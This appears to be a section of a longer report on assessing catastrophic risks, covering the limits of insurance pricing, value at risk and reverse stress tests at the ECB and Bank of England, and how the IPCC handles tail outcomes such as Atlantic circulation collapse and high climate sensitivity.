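The price of insurance against such a loss can be too low because an insurer cannot lose more than it has. Take a company with $5 billion in capital that insures against a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a $100 billion loss. The expected claims are $100 million a year, but the company can pay at most $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 million a year. It could charge a small fraction of the expected claims and still expect a profit, and its customers would discover only after the disaster that it could not pay them in full. This happened on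 a small scale in Florida. Eight of the insurers that Hurricane Andrew ruined had capital of between $1.4 million and $4.4 million each, and the failed companies left more than $400 million in unpaid claims for others to cover.

The price can also be too high. The invented insurer would need $600 million to survive the worst storm in the table. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital costs $30 million a year, more than four times the average annual loss. A large reinsurer could provide the capital more cheaply. Someone who saw only the premium could not tell how much of it was for the risk, how much was for capital and how much was added for ambiguity.

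Prices also rise after a disaster even when the hazard has not changed. Reinsurance for Florida became much more expensive after Hurricane Andrew, although a hurricane was no more likely to strike in 1993 than in 1991. Prices rose partly because estimates had improved and partly because the losses had left a shortage of capital.

The price of insurance against a catastrophe that would destroy the insurance market itself is almost no guide to how likely the catastrophe is. An insurer that promised to pay if the world's financial system collapsed, or if humanity died out, would never have to pay. It could sell the policy for a dollar and make a profit whether the annual probability was 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion, and no sensible customer would buy it.

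Insurers may do more good as inspectors. In nineteenth-century New England, textile mills formed mutual companies to insure one another against fire. In 1865, the president of one company visited a mill and offered to renew its policy at the same price if the owner added another pump, and at a higher price if not. The companies also tested hoses and lanterns, and one would insure only mills with automatic sprinklers. They did not need to estimate the total risk accurately to know that a pump reduced it. But mills burned often enough for the insurers to learn which precautions worked. An insurer inspecting an AI company for the risk of a first catastrophe would have to get that knowledge elsewhere.

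## Reverse stress testing for financial crises

An insurer can refuse to cover a loss it cannot estimate, but a bank that lends and trades is exposed to financial crises even if no one has estimated the risk. Before 2008, large banks measured their risk daily from recent prices. Their main measure was value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $14 million at the 99% level, it should lose more than that on about 1 trading day in 100, or two or three times a year.

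In the simplest version of value at risk, analysts take the standard deviation of daily price changes over the past year or so and assume a bell curve, on which 1% of days are more than 2.33 standard deviations below average. For $1 billion of shares with a daily standard deviation of 0.6%, the value at risk is 2.33 × $6 million, or about $14 million. If prices had been five times as volatile that year, it would be $70 million. A calm year therefore makes a portfolio look safe, and a bank that limits its value at risk can respond by buying more.

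Like an insurer's probable maximum loss, value at risk does not show how bad the worst 1% of cases could be. A bank's value at risk could be $14 million whether its worst day would cost $15 million or ruin the bank.

### The 25-standard-deviation days

In August 2007, hedge funds that used computer models to pick shares lost heavily within a few days. Goldman Sachs ran some of them, and its chief financial officer, David Viniar, told the Financial Times that the bank had seen 25-standard-deviation moves "several days in a row".

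On a bell curve, the chance of a 25-standard-deviation loss on any given day is about 3 in 10¹³⁸, and the universe is only about 5 × 10¹² days old. Suppose a risk manager was 99.9999% sure of this model and gave such a loss a 1 in 100,000 daily chance if the model was wrong. After one such loss, the odds would be more than 10¹²⁶ to 1 that the model was wrong, so no reasonable amount of prior confidence would be enough to sustain belief in it.

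The odds of 1 in 100,000 roughly match a power law with an exponent of 3, Sornette's figure for daily stock returns. But even with a fat tail, several such days in a row are very unlikely unless one fall leads to the next, as in the Nasdaq's crashes. That probably happened here, because many funds had borrowed money to buy the same shares, so one fund's sales could force others to sell. The standard deviation also came from a calmer period. If volatility had since risen tenfold, a 25-standard-deviation loss was really one of 2.5 standard deviations, which a bell curve produces about 1 day in 160.

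### Who chooses the scenario

Banks also ran stress tests, in which they estimated what they would lose in a scenario such as a recession with a 30% fall in house prices. Banks didn't need to know how often the scenario happens, but someone had to choose it. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, reported in 2009 that even the scenarios banks called severe had typically produced estimated losses no larger than three months' earnings.

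That year, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England recounted a banker's explanation for this. The banker said staff had no reason to show their managers a severe scenario, because in a shock that bad they would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway.

A regulator doesn't have that conflict of interest but can still choose the wrong scenario. The Federal Reserve's most severe scenario for 2022 was a deep recession with very low interest rates. Instead, rates rose quickly, which cut the value of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds. In March 2023, its depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. The bank was not yet part of the Federal Reserve's tests, but the 2022 scenario would have missed its main weakness anyway, because bonds gain value when rates fall.

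### Working back from the loss

In a reverse stress test, analysts start from a failure and search for the scenarios that would cause it. This resembles a premortem, except that they can do part of the search with mathematics.

Let x be a list of shocks, such as the percentage falls in share and property prices, and let a be the bank's exposures, meaning how much it loses for each unit of each shock. In a linear portfolio, losses grow in proportion to the shocks, so the total loss is aᵀx: multiply each shock by its exposure and add up the results. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each factor varies and how closely the factors move together. If the shocks follow bell curves centred on zero, a combination becomes less likely as this quantity grows:

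xᵀΣ⁻¹x

The analyst therefore looks for the smallest value of this quantity among all the combinations that cause a loss L large enough to end the firm. At the minimum, shifting a little of the loss from one factor to another cannot make the combination any likelier. That condition makes x proportional to Σa, and scaling it so that the loss equals L gives

x = LΣa/(aᵀΣa)

Suppose a bank loses $0.1 billion for each percentage point that share prices fall and $0.3 billion for each point that property prices fall, and that a loss (L) of $13 billion would make it fail. The annual standard deviations are 20 points for shares and 10 for property. Let a be the vector of losses per point, (0.1, 0.3), and Σ the covariance matrix of the price changes. If the two prices are uncorrelated, Σa is (40, 30) and aᵀΣa is 13, which equals L, so the most likely scenario that causes failure is a 40% fall in shares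 and a 30% fall in property. The size of the loss in portfolio standard deviations is L/√(aᵀΣa), or 3.6, which gives its probability.

| Assumption | Fall in shares | Fall in property | Annual chance of losing $13bn or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 40% | 30% | 1 in 6,400 |
| Correlation of 0.8 | 51% | 26% | 1 in 320 |
| No correlation, both twice as volatile | 40% | 30% | 1 in 28 |

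Prices that usually move separately often fall together in a crisis. If property and share prices have a correlation of 0.8, a fall in property usually comes with a large fall in shares, so shares account for more of the loss. This correlation also makes the bank 20 times as likely to fail.

Doubling the volatility makes failure more than 200 times as likely but leaves the scenario unchanged, because Σ is in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula and the change cancels. The scenario can therefore remain valid despite the kind of error that made the probabilities so wrong in 2007.

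### More than one way to fail

The most likely scenario may be only slightly more likely than others that look quite different. In the uncorrelated case, a 55% fall in shares combined with a 25% fall in property also costs $13 billion and is two-thirds as likely as the scenario in the table. Managers who prepared only for the exact falls in the table would be relying too heavily on the formula.

Searching only for the most likely ruinous scenario is more dangerous when losses are not linear. Suppose a bank has sold its customers protection against large moves in interest rates, and either a rise of 3 points or a fall of 3.2 points would ruin it. The search would find only the rise. The managers might then insure against a rise and leave the bank just as exposed to a fall.

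Analysts can find more than one scenario in which a bank fails by starting the search from many points, or by excluding the area around the first answer and searching again. They can also simulate a million years, keep those in which the bank fails, and group similar scenarios together. If the bank had a 1 in 6,400 chance of failing in any year, that would leave about 160 failures to group. But all these methods cover only the factors included in the model.

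A reverse stress test can reveal only scenarios that its model can represent. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, met its capital requirements in 2007, but it depended on selling bonds secured on its mortgages and on borrowing from other institutions. Both sources of funding dried up that August, and its depositors began a run in September. Analysts could not have found that scenario with a model containing only house prices and interest rates.

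Britain's Financial Services Authority required banks, insurers and large investment firms to run reverse stress tests from December 2010. Firms had to identify the scenarios most likely to make their business unviable. A business could become unviable well before its capital ran out if customers and lenders lost confidence. The Basel Committee had recommended reverse stress tests in 2009, and European supervisors included them in their guidelines in 2010.

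### The European Central Bank's test

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, ran a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk in 2026. It chose this design because geopolitical shocks are unpredictable, according to Insurance Journal's *Europe's Banks Face 'Unprecedentedly High' Risk of Shocks, ECB Warns* (2025).

The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* describes the design and results of a test in which each of 110 banks had to find a geopolitical scenario that would cut its capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. This ratio is shareholders' capital divided by the bank's assets, with the assets weighted by risk. The banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would provide new support.

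A bank that began with a capital ratio of 16% would still have 13% left, so the test was about surviving a crisis rather than what would make the bank fail. The ECB based the target loss on the historical record, although the scenarios did not have to come from it. Over the previous 15 to 20 years, European banking systems that lost capital in a given year typically lost 2.25 to 2.5 percentage points, and the ECB set the target slightly above that.

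The banks most often chose wars, disrupted supply chains, sanctions, political instability and cyberattacks. Most turned their stories into losses in a sensible way, but the exercise exposed several weaknesses:

- Several banks projected little strain on their cash and funding despite the large loss of capital, although the two usually go together in a crisis.
- Some models reacted in odd ways, for instance by showing smaller losses on loans under stress.
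- Some banks assumed they could keep expanding while the economy shrank.
- Many had the same rescue plans: 59% would cut or suspend dividends, 50% would reduce or stop new business, and 40% would sell loans or other assets.

Supervisors will follow up with each bank, and the weaknesses may affect its capital requirements.

### The Bank of England's scenarios

The Bank of England has instead chosen the scenario itself and studied how firms would react to one another. The Bank of England (2024) asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms how they would respond if interest rates and corporate borrowing costs jumped within ten working days. It combined their answers, made the scenario worse to reflect how those responses would affect markets, and asked the firms again.

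Firms other than banks would have had to find about £94 billion for margin calls, which are demands for extra collateral when a trade loses value or becomes riskier. Many expected to borrow more through repo, a short-term loan secured on bonds, but the banks said they generally would not lend more. Firms also planned to sell corporate bonds much faster than anyone would buy them. A firm testing itself alone could easily have missed both problems.

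The market for government bonds held up better, partly because funds had built larger reserves after a real crisis in 2022. But the result depended on firms' positions on 31 October 2023. At that time, hedge funds were lending more through repo there than they borrowed, but within a year they had become large net borrowers.

The second exercise concerns private markets, where funds lend to companies or buy them outside the stock market. It has 46 participants, including 17 managers of such funds, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *BoE weighs easing capital rules as stress test gathers pace* (2026). The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) sets out the scenario, in which British output falls by 4%, share prices fall by 35%, and the Bank's interest rate reaches 7%. The final report is due in 2027.

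| | Euro area banks, 2026 | British markets, 2023–24 | British private markets, 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A loss of capital | A ten-day market shock | A five-year recession |
| Who chose the scenario | Each bank | The central bank | The central bank |
| Participants | 110 banks | About 50 firms of many kinds | 46 firms of many kinds |
| Effects of firms on one another | Not modelled | Two rounds | Two rounds |

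The Bank is also considering a test of how AI could affect the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that complex financing for AI companies, shared technology and shared suppliers were tying the financial system more closely together. These ties make several problems more likely to occur at once, as the rise in correlation did in the two-factor example. Staff judged the severity of the private-markets recession by comparing it with past crises, but there is no past AI crisis to use for comparison.

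### How much the tests reveal

Some banks in the ECB's test needed statistically implausible shocks to reach the 3-point loss. The ECB notes that such a bank may really have little risk, or its models may not be sensitive enough to shocks. Under the formula, a model that understates every exposure by half returns shocks twice as large. The bank in the example would report that only falls of 80% in shares and 60% in property could ruin it, when falls of 40% and 30% would be enough. Its managers might find that reassuring, but a supervisor with 110 submissions can compare the bank with similar ones and ask why it looks so safe.

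Letting banks choose their scenarios also means they can overlook an important one. In *Crisis?*, Pielichata (2026) criticised the exercise for missing the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for Gulf oil, while some banks concentrated on tariffs. However, about a quarter of the banks included a Middle East conflict, and the ECB had asked each bank for the scenario that mattered most to it, not the most likely one. A bank that modelled a similar rise in energy prices from another cause would also have learned much of what it needed to know.

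The lack of feedback between firms is a more serious problem, because it can make a bank's rescue plan fail even if the bank has chosen the right scenario. Suppose a bank expects to sell €10 billion of loans at a 2% discount and lose €200 million. If 40% of the 110 banks try to sell at the same time and the discount reaches 15%, the bank loses €1.5 billion. The ECB could see that the plans clashed, but only a second round like the Bank of England's would have made the banks revise them.

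These exercises are good evidence that reverse and system-wide tests can expose flaws in models and plans. They don't show that banks taking such tests fail less often, and large banks fail too rarely for anyone to find out quickly.

The tests also don't estimate how likely their scenarios are. Grünbichler (2026), in *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price*, argues that only a market could price insurance against geopolitical losses, and that no such market exists. Even if one did, its prices would be as poor a guide to probability as other catastrophe premiums are. A bank that doesn't know the probability can still justify a cheap precaution, such as holding more cash, more easily than an expensive one.

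## Unlikely but severe outcomes in climate assessment

Climate scientists, like bank supervisors, must sometimes describe severe outcomes without knowing how likely they are. Governments rely mainly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews the published research every six or seven years. Government delegates then approve the main summaries line by line.

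The IPCC calls the worst cases "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes". *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026), the report of a joint workshop of the IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme, quotes the official definition, which covers outcomes whose probability is "low or not well known" but whose effects on society and ecosystems could be high. The definition combines two different situations, because a probability that is not well known may not be low.

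The IPCC also uses two scales for uncertainty. Likelihood terms stand for percentages: "very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Confidence runs from very low to very high, without percentages, and depends on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. In its 2021 report, the IPCC considered it very likely that the main Atlantic current system would weaken this century, a finding that R Street Institute's *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy* (2021) includes among its examples. The IPCC had only "medium confidence" that the system would not collapse abruptly before 2100. A port authority can't tell from that phrase whether the chance of collapse is 1% or 20%.

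### Whether consensus hides the tail

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama", and that the need for consensus can make this worse. Suppose nine of ten authors put the chance of a 2-metre rise in sea level at 1%, and the tenth puts it at 20%. The average is 2.9%, but if the group publishes only what all ten accept, it leaves out the tenth author's estimate.

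Something similar happened in 2007, when the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The projection left out any rapid acceleration of ice flow because the published research gave no agreed way to estimate it. The report disclosed the omission, yet many readers took 59 centimetres as the worst case. Even a complete "likely" range can leave up to a third of the probability outside it, so a city that builds for the top of the range may have a 1 in 6 chance of a higher sea.

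Others reply that poorly supported extreme estimates also mislead. Officials may treat a published figure as a forecast, and money they spend on a wall against 2 metres of sea-level rise cannot go to drains the city needs now. An assessment can reduce both problems by giving the extreme figure separately, with the evidence for it, as the IPCC did for sea level in 2021.

### High climate sensitivity

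Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at that level. Without feedbacks the answer would be about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and changes in ice and clouds also affect the result. If feedbacks turn each degree of warming into a further g degrees, and those into more, the total is

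S = 1.2/(1 − g)

A g of 0.6 gives an S of 3°C, 0.7 gives 4°C, 0.8 gives 6°C and 0.9 gives 12°C. Suppose scientists' uncertainty about g follows a bell curve centred on 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. There is then about a 2% chance that S is above 6°C and the same chance it is below 2°C, so the upper tail is much longer. In 2007 the IPCC gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C and said it could not exclude substantially higher values.

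Scientists have since narrowed the range by combining three kinds of evidence: satellite observations and detailed simulations of how clouds and water vapour respond to warming, thermometer records of warming since the nineteenth century, and evidence from past climates. At the height of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, larger ice sheets, more dust and less carbon dioxide cut the energy the Earth retained by roughly 8 watts per square metre, and the planet was about 6°C colder than in pre-industrial times. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre, so the same proportion gives a sensitivity of 3°C. A sensitivity of 6°C would imply that the ice age was about 12°C colder, which the geological evidence does not support.

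Suppose three kinds of evidence are each five times as probable with a climate sensitivity of 3°C as with one of 6°C. None would settle the matter alone, but if their errors are independent, together they multiply the odds favoring 3°C over 6°C by 125. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues made a full calculation of this kind and found a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C. A year later the IPCC adopted a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C.

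This result would be weaker if the lines of evidence shared an error. For example, clouds may respond differently in a warm world than they did in an ice age or in recent decades. When Sherwood's team tested several such possibilities, the upper limit rose, but the extreme values did not return.

### Rapid loss of Antarctic ice

Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock below sea level, and in many places the rock slopes down inland. Floating ice shelves hold the sheet back. If warm seawater thins them, the ice behind them retreats into deeper water. The ice there is thicker and flows into the sea faster, so the retreat may continue even if the water gets no warmer. In a second, disputed mechanism, the shelves break up and leave ice cliffs so tall that they collapse under their own weight, exposing more tall cliffs behind them.

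In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard added the collapse of ice cliffs to an ice model and found that Antarctica alone could raise sea level by more than a metre by 2100. Tamsin Edwards and colleagues showed in 2019 that the model could reproduce past sea levels without cliff collapse. In 2021 DeConto's group cut its estimate for high emissions to about a third of a metre.

The IPCC's 2021 report dealt with the dispute by giving two figures. For very high emissions, the panel put the likely sea-level rise by 2100 at 0.63 to 1.01 metres, based on processes that scientists understood reasonably well. It added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, but did not say how likely that was. Time magazine attributed the gap between the figures to the difficulty of understanding how ice sheets melt.

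Evidence from past climates makes large ice losses credible but is less informative about their speed. About 125,000 years ago, when the world was roughly 1°C warmer than before industrialisation, sea level was probably 5 to 10 metres higher than today. Coastal planners also need to know whether the ice took centuries or millennia to melt, but the evidence is too coarse to show which.

### Collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation

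*A ‘monster web’ of ocean currents is set to collapse* (Kalvelage, 2026) describes how the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation carries heat from the tropics to the north. Warm, salty water flows north near the surface, cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Salt makes the water denser, which helps it sink. If rain and melting ice dilute the water, less of it sinks, so the current slows and brings less salt, which slows it further. Past some threshold, this feedback could shut down most of the circulation, cooling northern Europe and shifting tropical rains.

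A system close to such a threshold usually recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. Let λ be the rate of recovery per year. If random weather keeps disturbing the current, the correlation between its strength in one year and the next is e^(−λ), and the variance of its strength is proportional to 1/λ. When λ falls from 1 to 0.2, the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.82 and the variance grows fivefold. Researchers can look for both changes in a record of the current's strength without knowing exactly what is weakening it.

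Continuous measurements across the Atlantic began only in 2004, so researchers substitute sea temperatures south of Greenland, which have been recorded since the nineteenth century. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used these temperatures to forecast a collapse around 2057, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095. Their method relies on the simplest model of a threshold, in which λ² falls in a straight line under steadily growing pressure and reaches zero at the collapse. For example, if λ² were 1.0 in 1920 and 0.5 in 1990, the line would reach zero in 2060. If the 1990 value were 0.7 instead, the line would reach zero in 2153.

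Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues repeated the forecast in 2024 with other temperature records and other substitutes for the current, and got dates from 2050 to 8065. Early ships took few measurements, so better coverage can change the variance even if the ocean has not changed. The usual indicators can also give false warnings. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) used a simple ocean model in which fast change, rather than a fixed threshold, causes the collapse, and the indicators gave warnings in runs that never collapsed. Research at Utrecht University suggests that the speed of warming may also determine whether the real current collapses, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026).

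Larger climate models have produced conflicting results:

- In February 2025 Jonathan Baker and colleagues reported that the circulation weakened but did not collapse in 34 models under extreme warming or large additions of fresh water. Winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water up.
- *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) found critical slowing down in both observations and models. The models matched the observed signal only when they had warmed beyond the Paris Agreement's goal, so they may make the circulation look too stable.
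- In August 2025 Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined projections that continue past 2100. Under high emissions, the circulation shrank to a weak, shallow remnant in every model.

The disagreement is partly about definitions and time spans. One team may call an ocean current at a third of its former strength "weakened" while another calls it "collapsed", and a model run that stops in 2100 cannot show a shutdown in 2150.

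In June 2026, 61 specialists met to compare the evidence on the Atlantic Ocean circulation. They broadly agreed that it will weaken and that 20 years of direct measurements is too short a record to separate the effect of warming from natural swings (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*). They disagreed about whether it has already weakened and whether realistic warming could make it collapse. They also thought the evidence for total collapses during and just after the last ice age was weaker than scientists once believed.

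The group judged critical slowing down "not yet fit for purpose" as a warning sign in the real ocean, partly because of false alarms. It also recommended testing models with rising carbon dioxide. Modellers have often added fresh water to the simulated Atlantic instead, sometimes faster than Greenland's ice could realistically melt. The forecast of a collapse in 2057 is therefore not a sound basis for planning, but its flaws don't make a collapse unlikely.

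### Working without probabilities

A physical storyline traces one chain of events from cause to consequence without assigning it a probability. For the Atlantic, the chain might run from melting in Greenland to drier summers and failed harvests in Britain. Paul Ritchie and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a collapse of the Atlantic circulation could cut the share of British land suitable for crops from 32% to 7% unless farmers irrigated. Officials can ask whether the country could feed itself in that case before anyone knows the odds. *High‐impact low-likelihood climate scenarios for risk assessment in the UK* (Arnell, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) provides British planners with a set of extreme cases.

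In expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for probabilities directly. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues questioned 22 ice-sheet experts for a 2019 study and gave more weight to those who had done well on test questions with known answers. For a world 5°C warmer in 2100, the combined answers implied a 5% chance that sea level would rise by more than about 2.4 metres. Researchers can use the test questions to identify experts who judge their own uncertainty well, but not to find out whether all 22 share a mistaken view of how ice sheets behave.

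Large ensembles are sets of many simulations of the same climate, each with slightly different weather. They can produce extremes that are missing from a short record. In 2017 Vikki Thompson and colleagues at Britain's Met Office used one to estimate that south-east England had a 7% chance each year of a winter month wetter than any on record, or about an even chance over ten years.

Modellers can check such simulations against ordinary winters, but running a model more times cannot make up for a process missing from it. WCRP and IPCC note that current Earth system models leave out the interaction between ice sheets and ocean circulation. Evidence from past climates can reveal missing processes, although no earlier period matches the speed of today's warming.

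### Weitzman's dismal theorem

An economist comparing the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming has to put some number on these tails. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the tail could decide the whole calculation. His "dismal theorem" rests on four premises:

1. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are. If its value is 1/C², where C is consumption as a share of today's, then at 1% of today's consumption it is worth 10,000 times as much.
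2. The logarithm of future consumption has an unknown spread, because it depends on uncertain multipliers such as climate sensitivity.
3. People have to estimate that spread from a limited number of observations, and nothing they knew beforehand puts a firm ceiling on it.
4. Nothing limits how far consumption could fall.

If people knew the spread of possible outcomes, they could use a bell curve. Because they don't, they have to average over bell curves of every possible width, which produces a fat tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but it remains a power law after any finite number of them.

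Suppose that power law has an exponent of 10, and each step is a fall in consumption by a factor of e (about 2.7). Each step makes an extra unit of consumption 7.4 times as valuable. Going from 20 steps to 21 cuts the probability by only 39%, so probability times value grows about 4.5 times, and it keeps growing with every further step. The expected value of an extra unit in the future is therefore infinite, and society should give up almost anything today to secure one. If the probabilities followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one step, going from 20 steps to 21 would cut the probability by a factor of 800 million, and the expected value would be finite.

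People would have died long before consumption fell twenty steps, to two billionths of today's level. Weitzman accepted that the calculation needs a floor and based one on how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death. Depending on how he valued the survival of civilisation, the floor was 1% or 0.1% of today's consumption. If the chance of hitting the floor were 1 in 10,000, that outcome would add 1 to the expected value with the 1% floor and 100 with the 0.1% floor. The expected value is no longer infinite, but it still depends on the level of the floor, which nobody can measure.

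To show that the problem mattered in practice, Weitzman averaged the upper limits from 22 studies and got a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7°C, which corresponds to a feedback gain, g, of about 0.83. He then added 0.067 to g for greenhouse gases that warming might release from soils and other natural stores, which raised the 7°C threshold to 11.5°C. He settled on a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance that it would cause more than 20°C, and called these figures "wildly uncertain".

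Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, criticized both the premises and the numbers. He argued that if losing all consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact is 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. He also showed that a fat tail alone does not make the expected value infinite. In his simplified version, where consumption itself has a power-law tail with exponent k, this happens only if risk aversion (the 2 in 1/C²) is at least k + 1.

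Nordhaus estimated k from economic collapses in 188 countries since 1950, and most of his estimates were between about 2.3 and 4.5. At k = 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he thought was higher than people normally show. But the rest of the world could still trade with those countries and send them aid, so their collapses are weak evidence about a global collapse.

Nordhaus's objection to the temperature figures is stronger. Averaging the upper limits of separate studies ignores their combined evidence. In his example, one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, and averaging their limits gives a figure 18 times too high. He also used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that climate sensitivity could not be above about 12°C. Sherwood's team later combined the evidence as Nordhaus recommended, and most of the tail Weitzman had relied on disappeared.

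Weitzman anticipated part of this reply. Even if physics limits warming, nobody knows how much damage 6°C or 8°C would do, so the distribution of losses could still have a fat tail. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. The theorem does not justify unlimited spending on climate policy, but an analyst who cuts off the tail should show that including it would not change the recommended policy much.

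### The call to study catastrophic warming

To estimate those unknown damages, Kemp and colleagues proposed studying how warming might cause mass extinctions, mass human deaths and chains of failure such as war or financial collapse, and then considering the results together with other global dangers. They defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. They cited a study of the four largest maize-producing regions as an example of damage that grows faster than temperature. In that study, the yearly chance of production losses above 10% rose from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C.

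Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied that research already relied heavily on scenarios with very high emissions. *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, by Pielke, one of those colleagues, also disputed the claim that the world was on track for as much as 3.9°C of warming by 2100, and objected to using catastrophic scenarios to motivate political action. *Reply to Burgess et al*, by Kemp, Xu and colleagues, answered that counting high-emissions scenarios is a poor way to measure how much research addresses catastrophe.

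"Climate Endgame" is right about the gap in research on catastrophic outcomes. Hundreds of studies can use a very hot scenario to estimate crop yields or flood damage without examining whether governments would survive the effects. But some of the paper's figures are on the high side. It gives an 18% chance that climate sensitivity is above 4.5°C. If two-thirds of the probability lies in the IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and the rest is split evenly on either side, about 17% lies above 4°C, and less than that above 4.5°C.

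The IPCC's seventh assessment, now under way, will be the first to have a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and low-likelihood, high-impact events. The workshop in November 2025 recommended that the assessment's authors develop storylines, compare futures with and without a collapse, and look at individual model runs as well as the average of many, since an average can hide the one run in which the current shuts down. The authors may reject these recommendations.

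The participants also wanted to replace the term "low-likelihood, high-impact", because readers assume that the IPCC has assessed the likelihood and found it low. They suggested "High Impact Potential" for events that would have severe large-scale effects and whose probability is not well known. The new term would suit a collapse of the Atlantic circulation or a 2-metre sea-level rise. It fits a climate sensitivity above 5°C less well, because scientists now have a rough estimate of that probability, and it is low.
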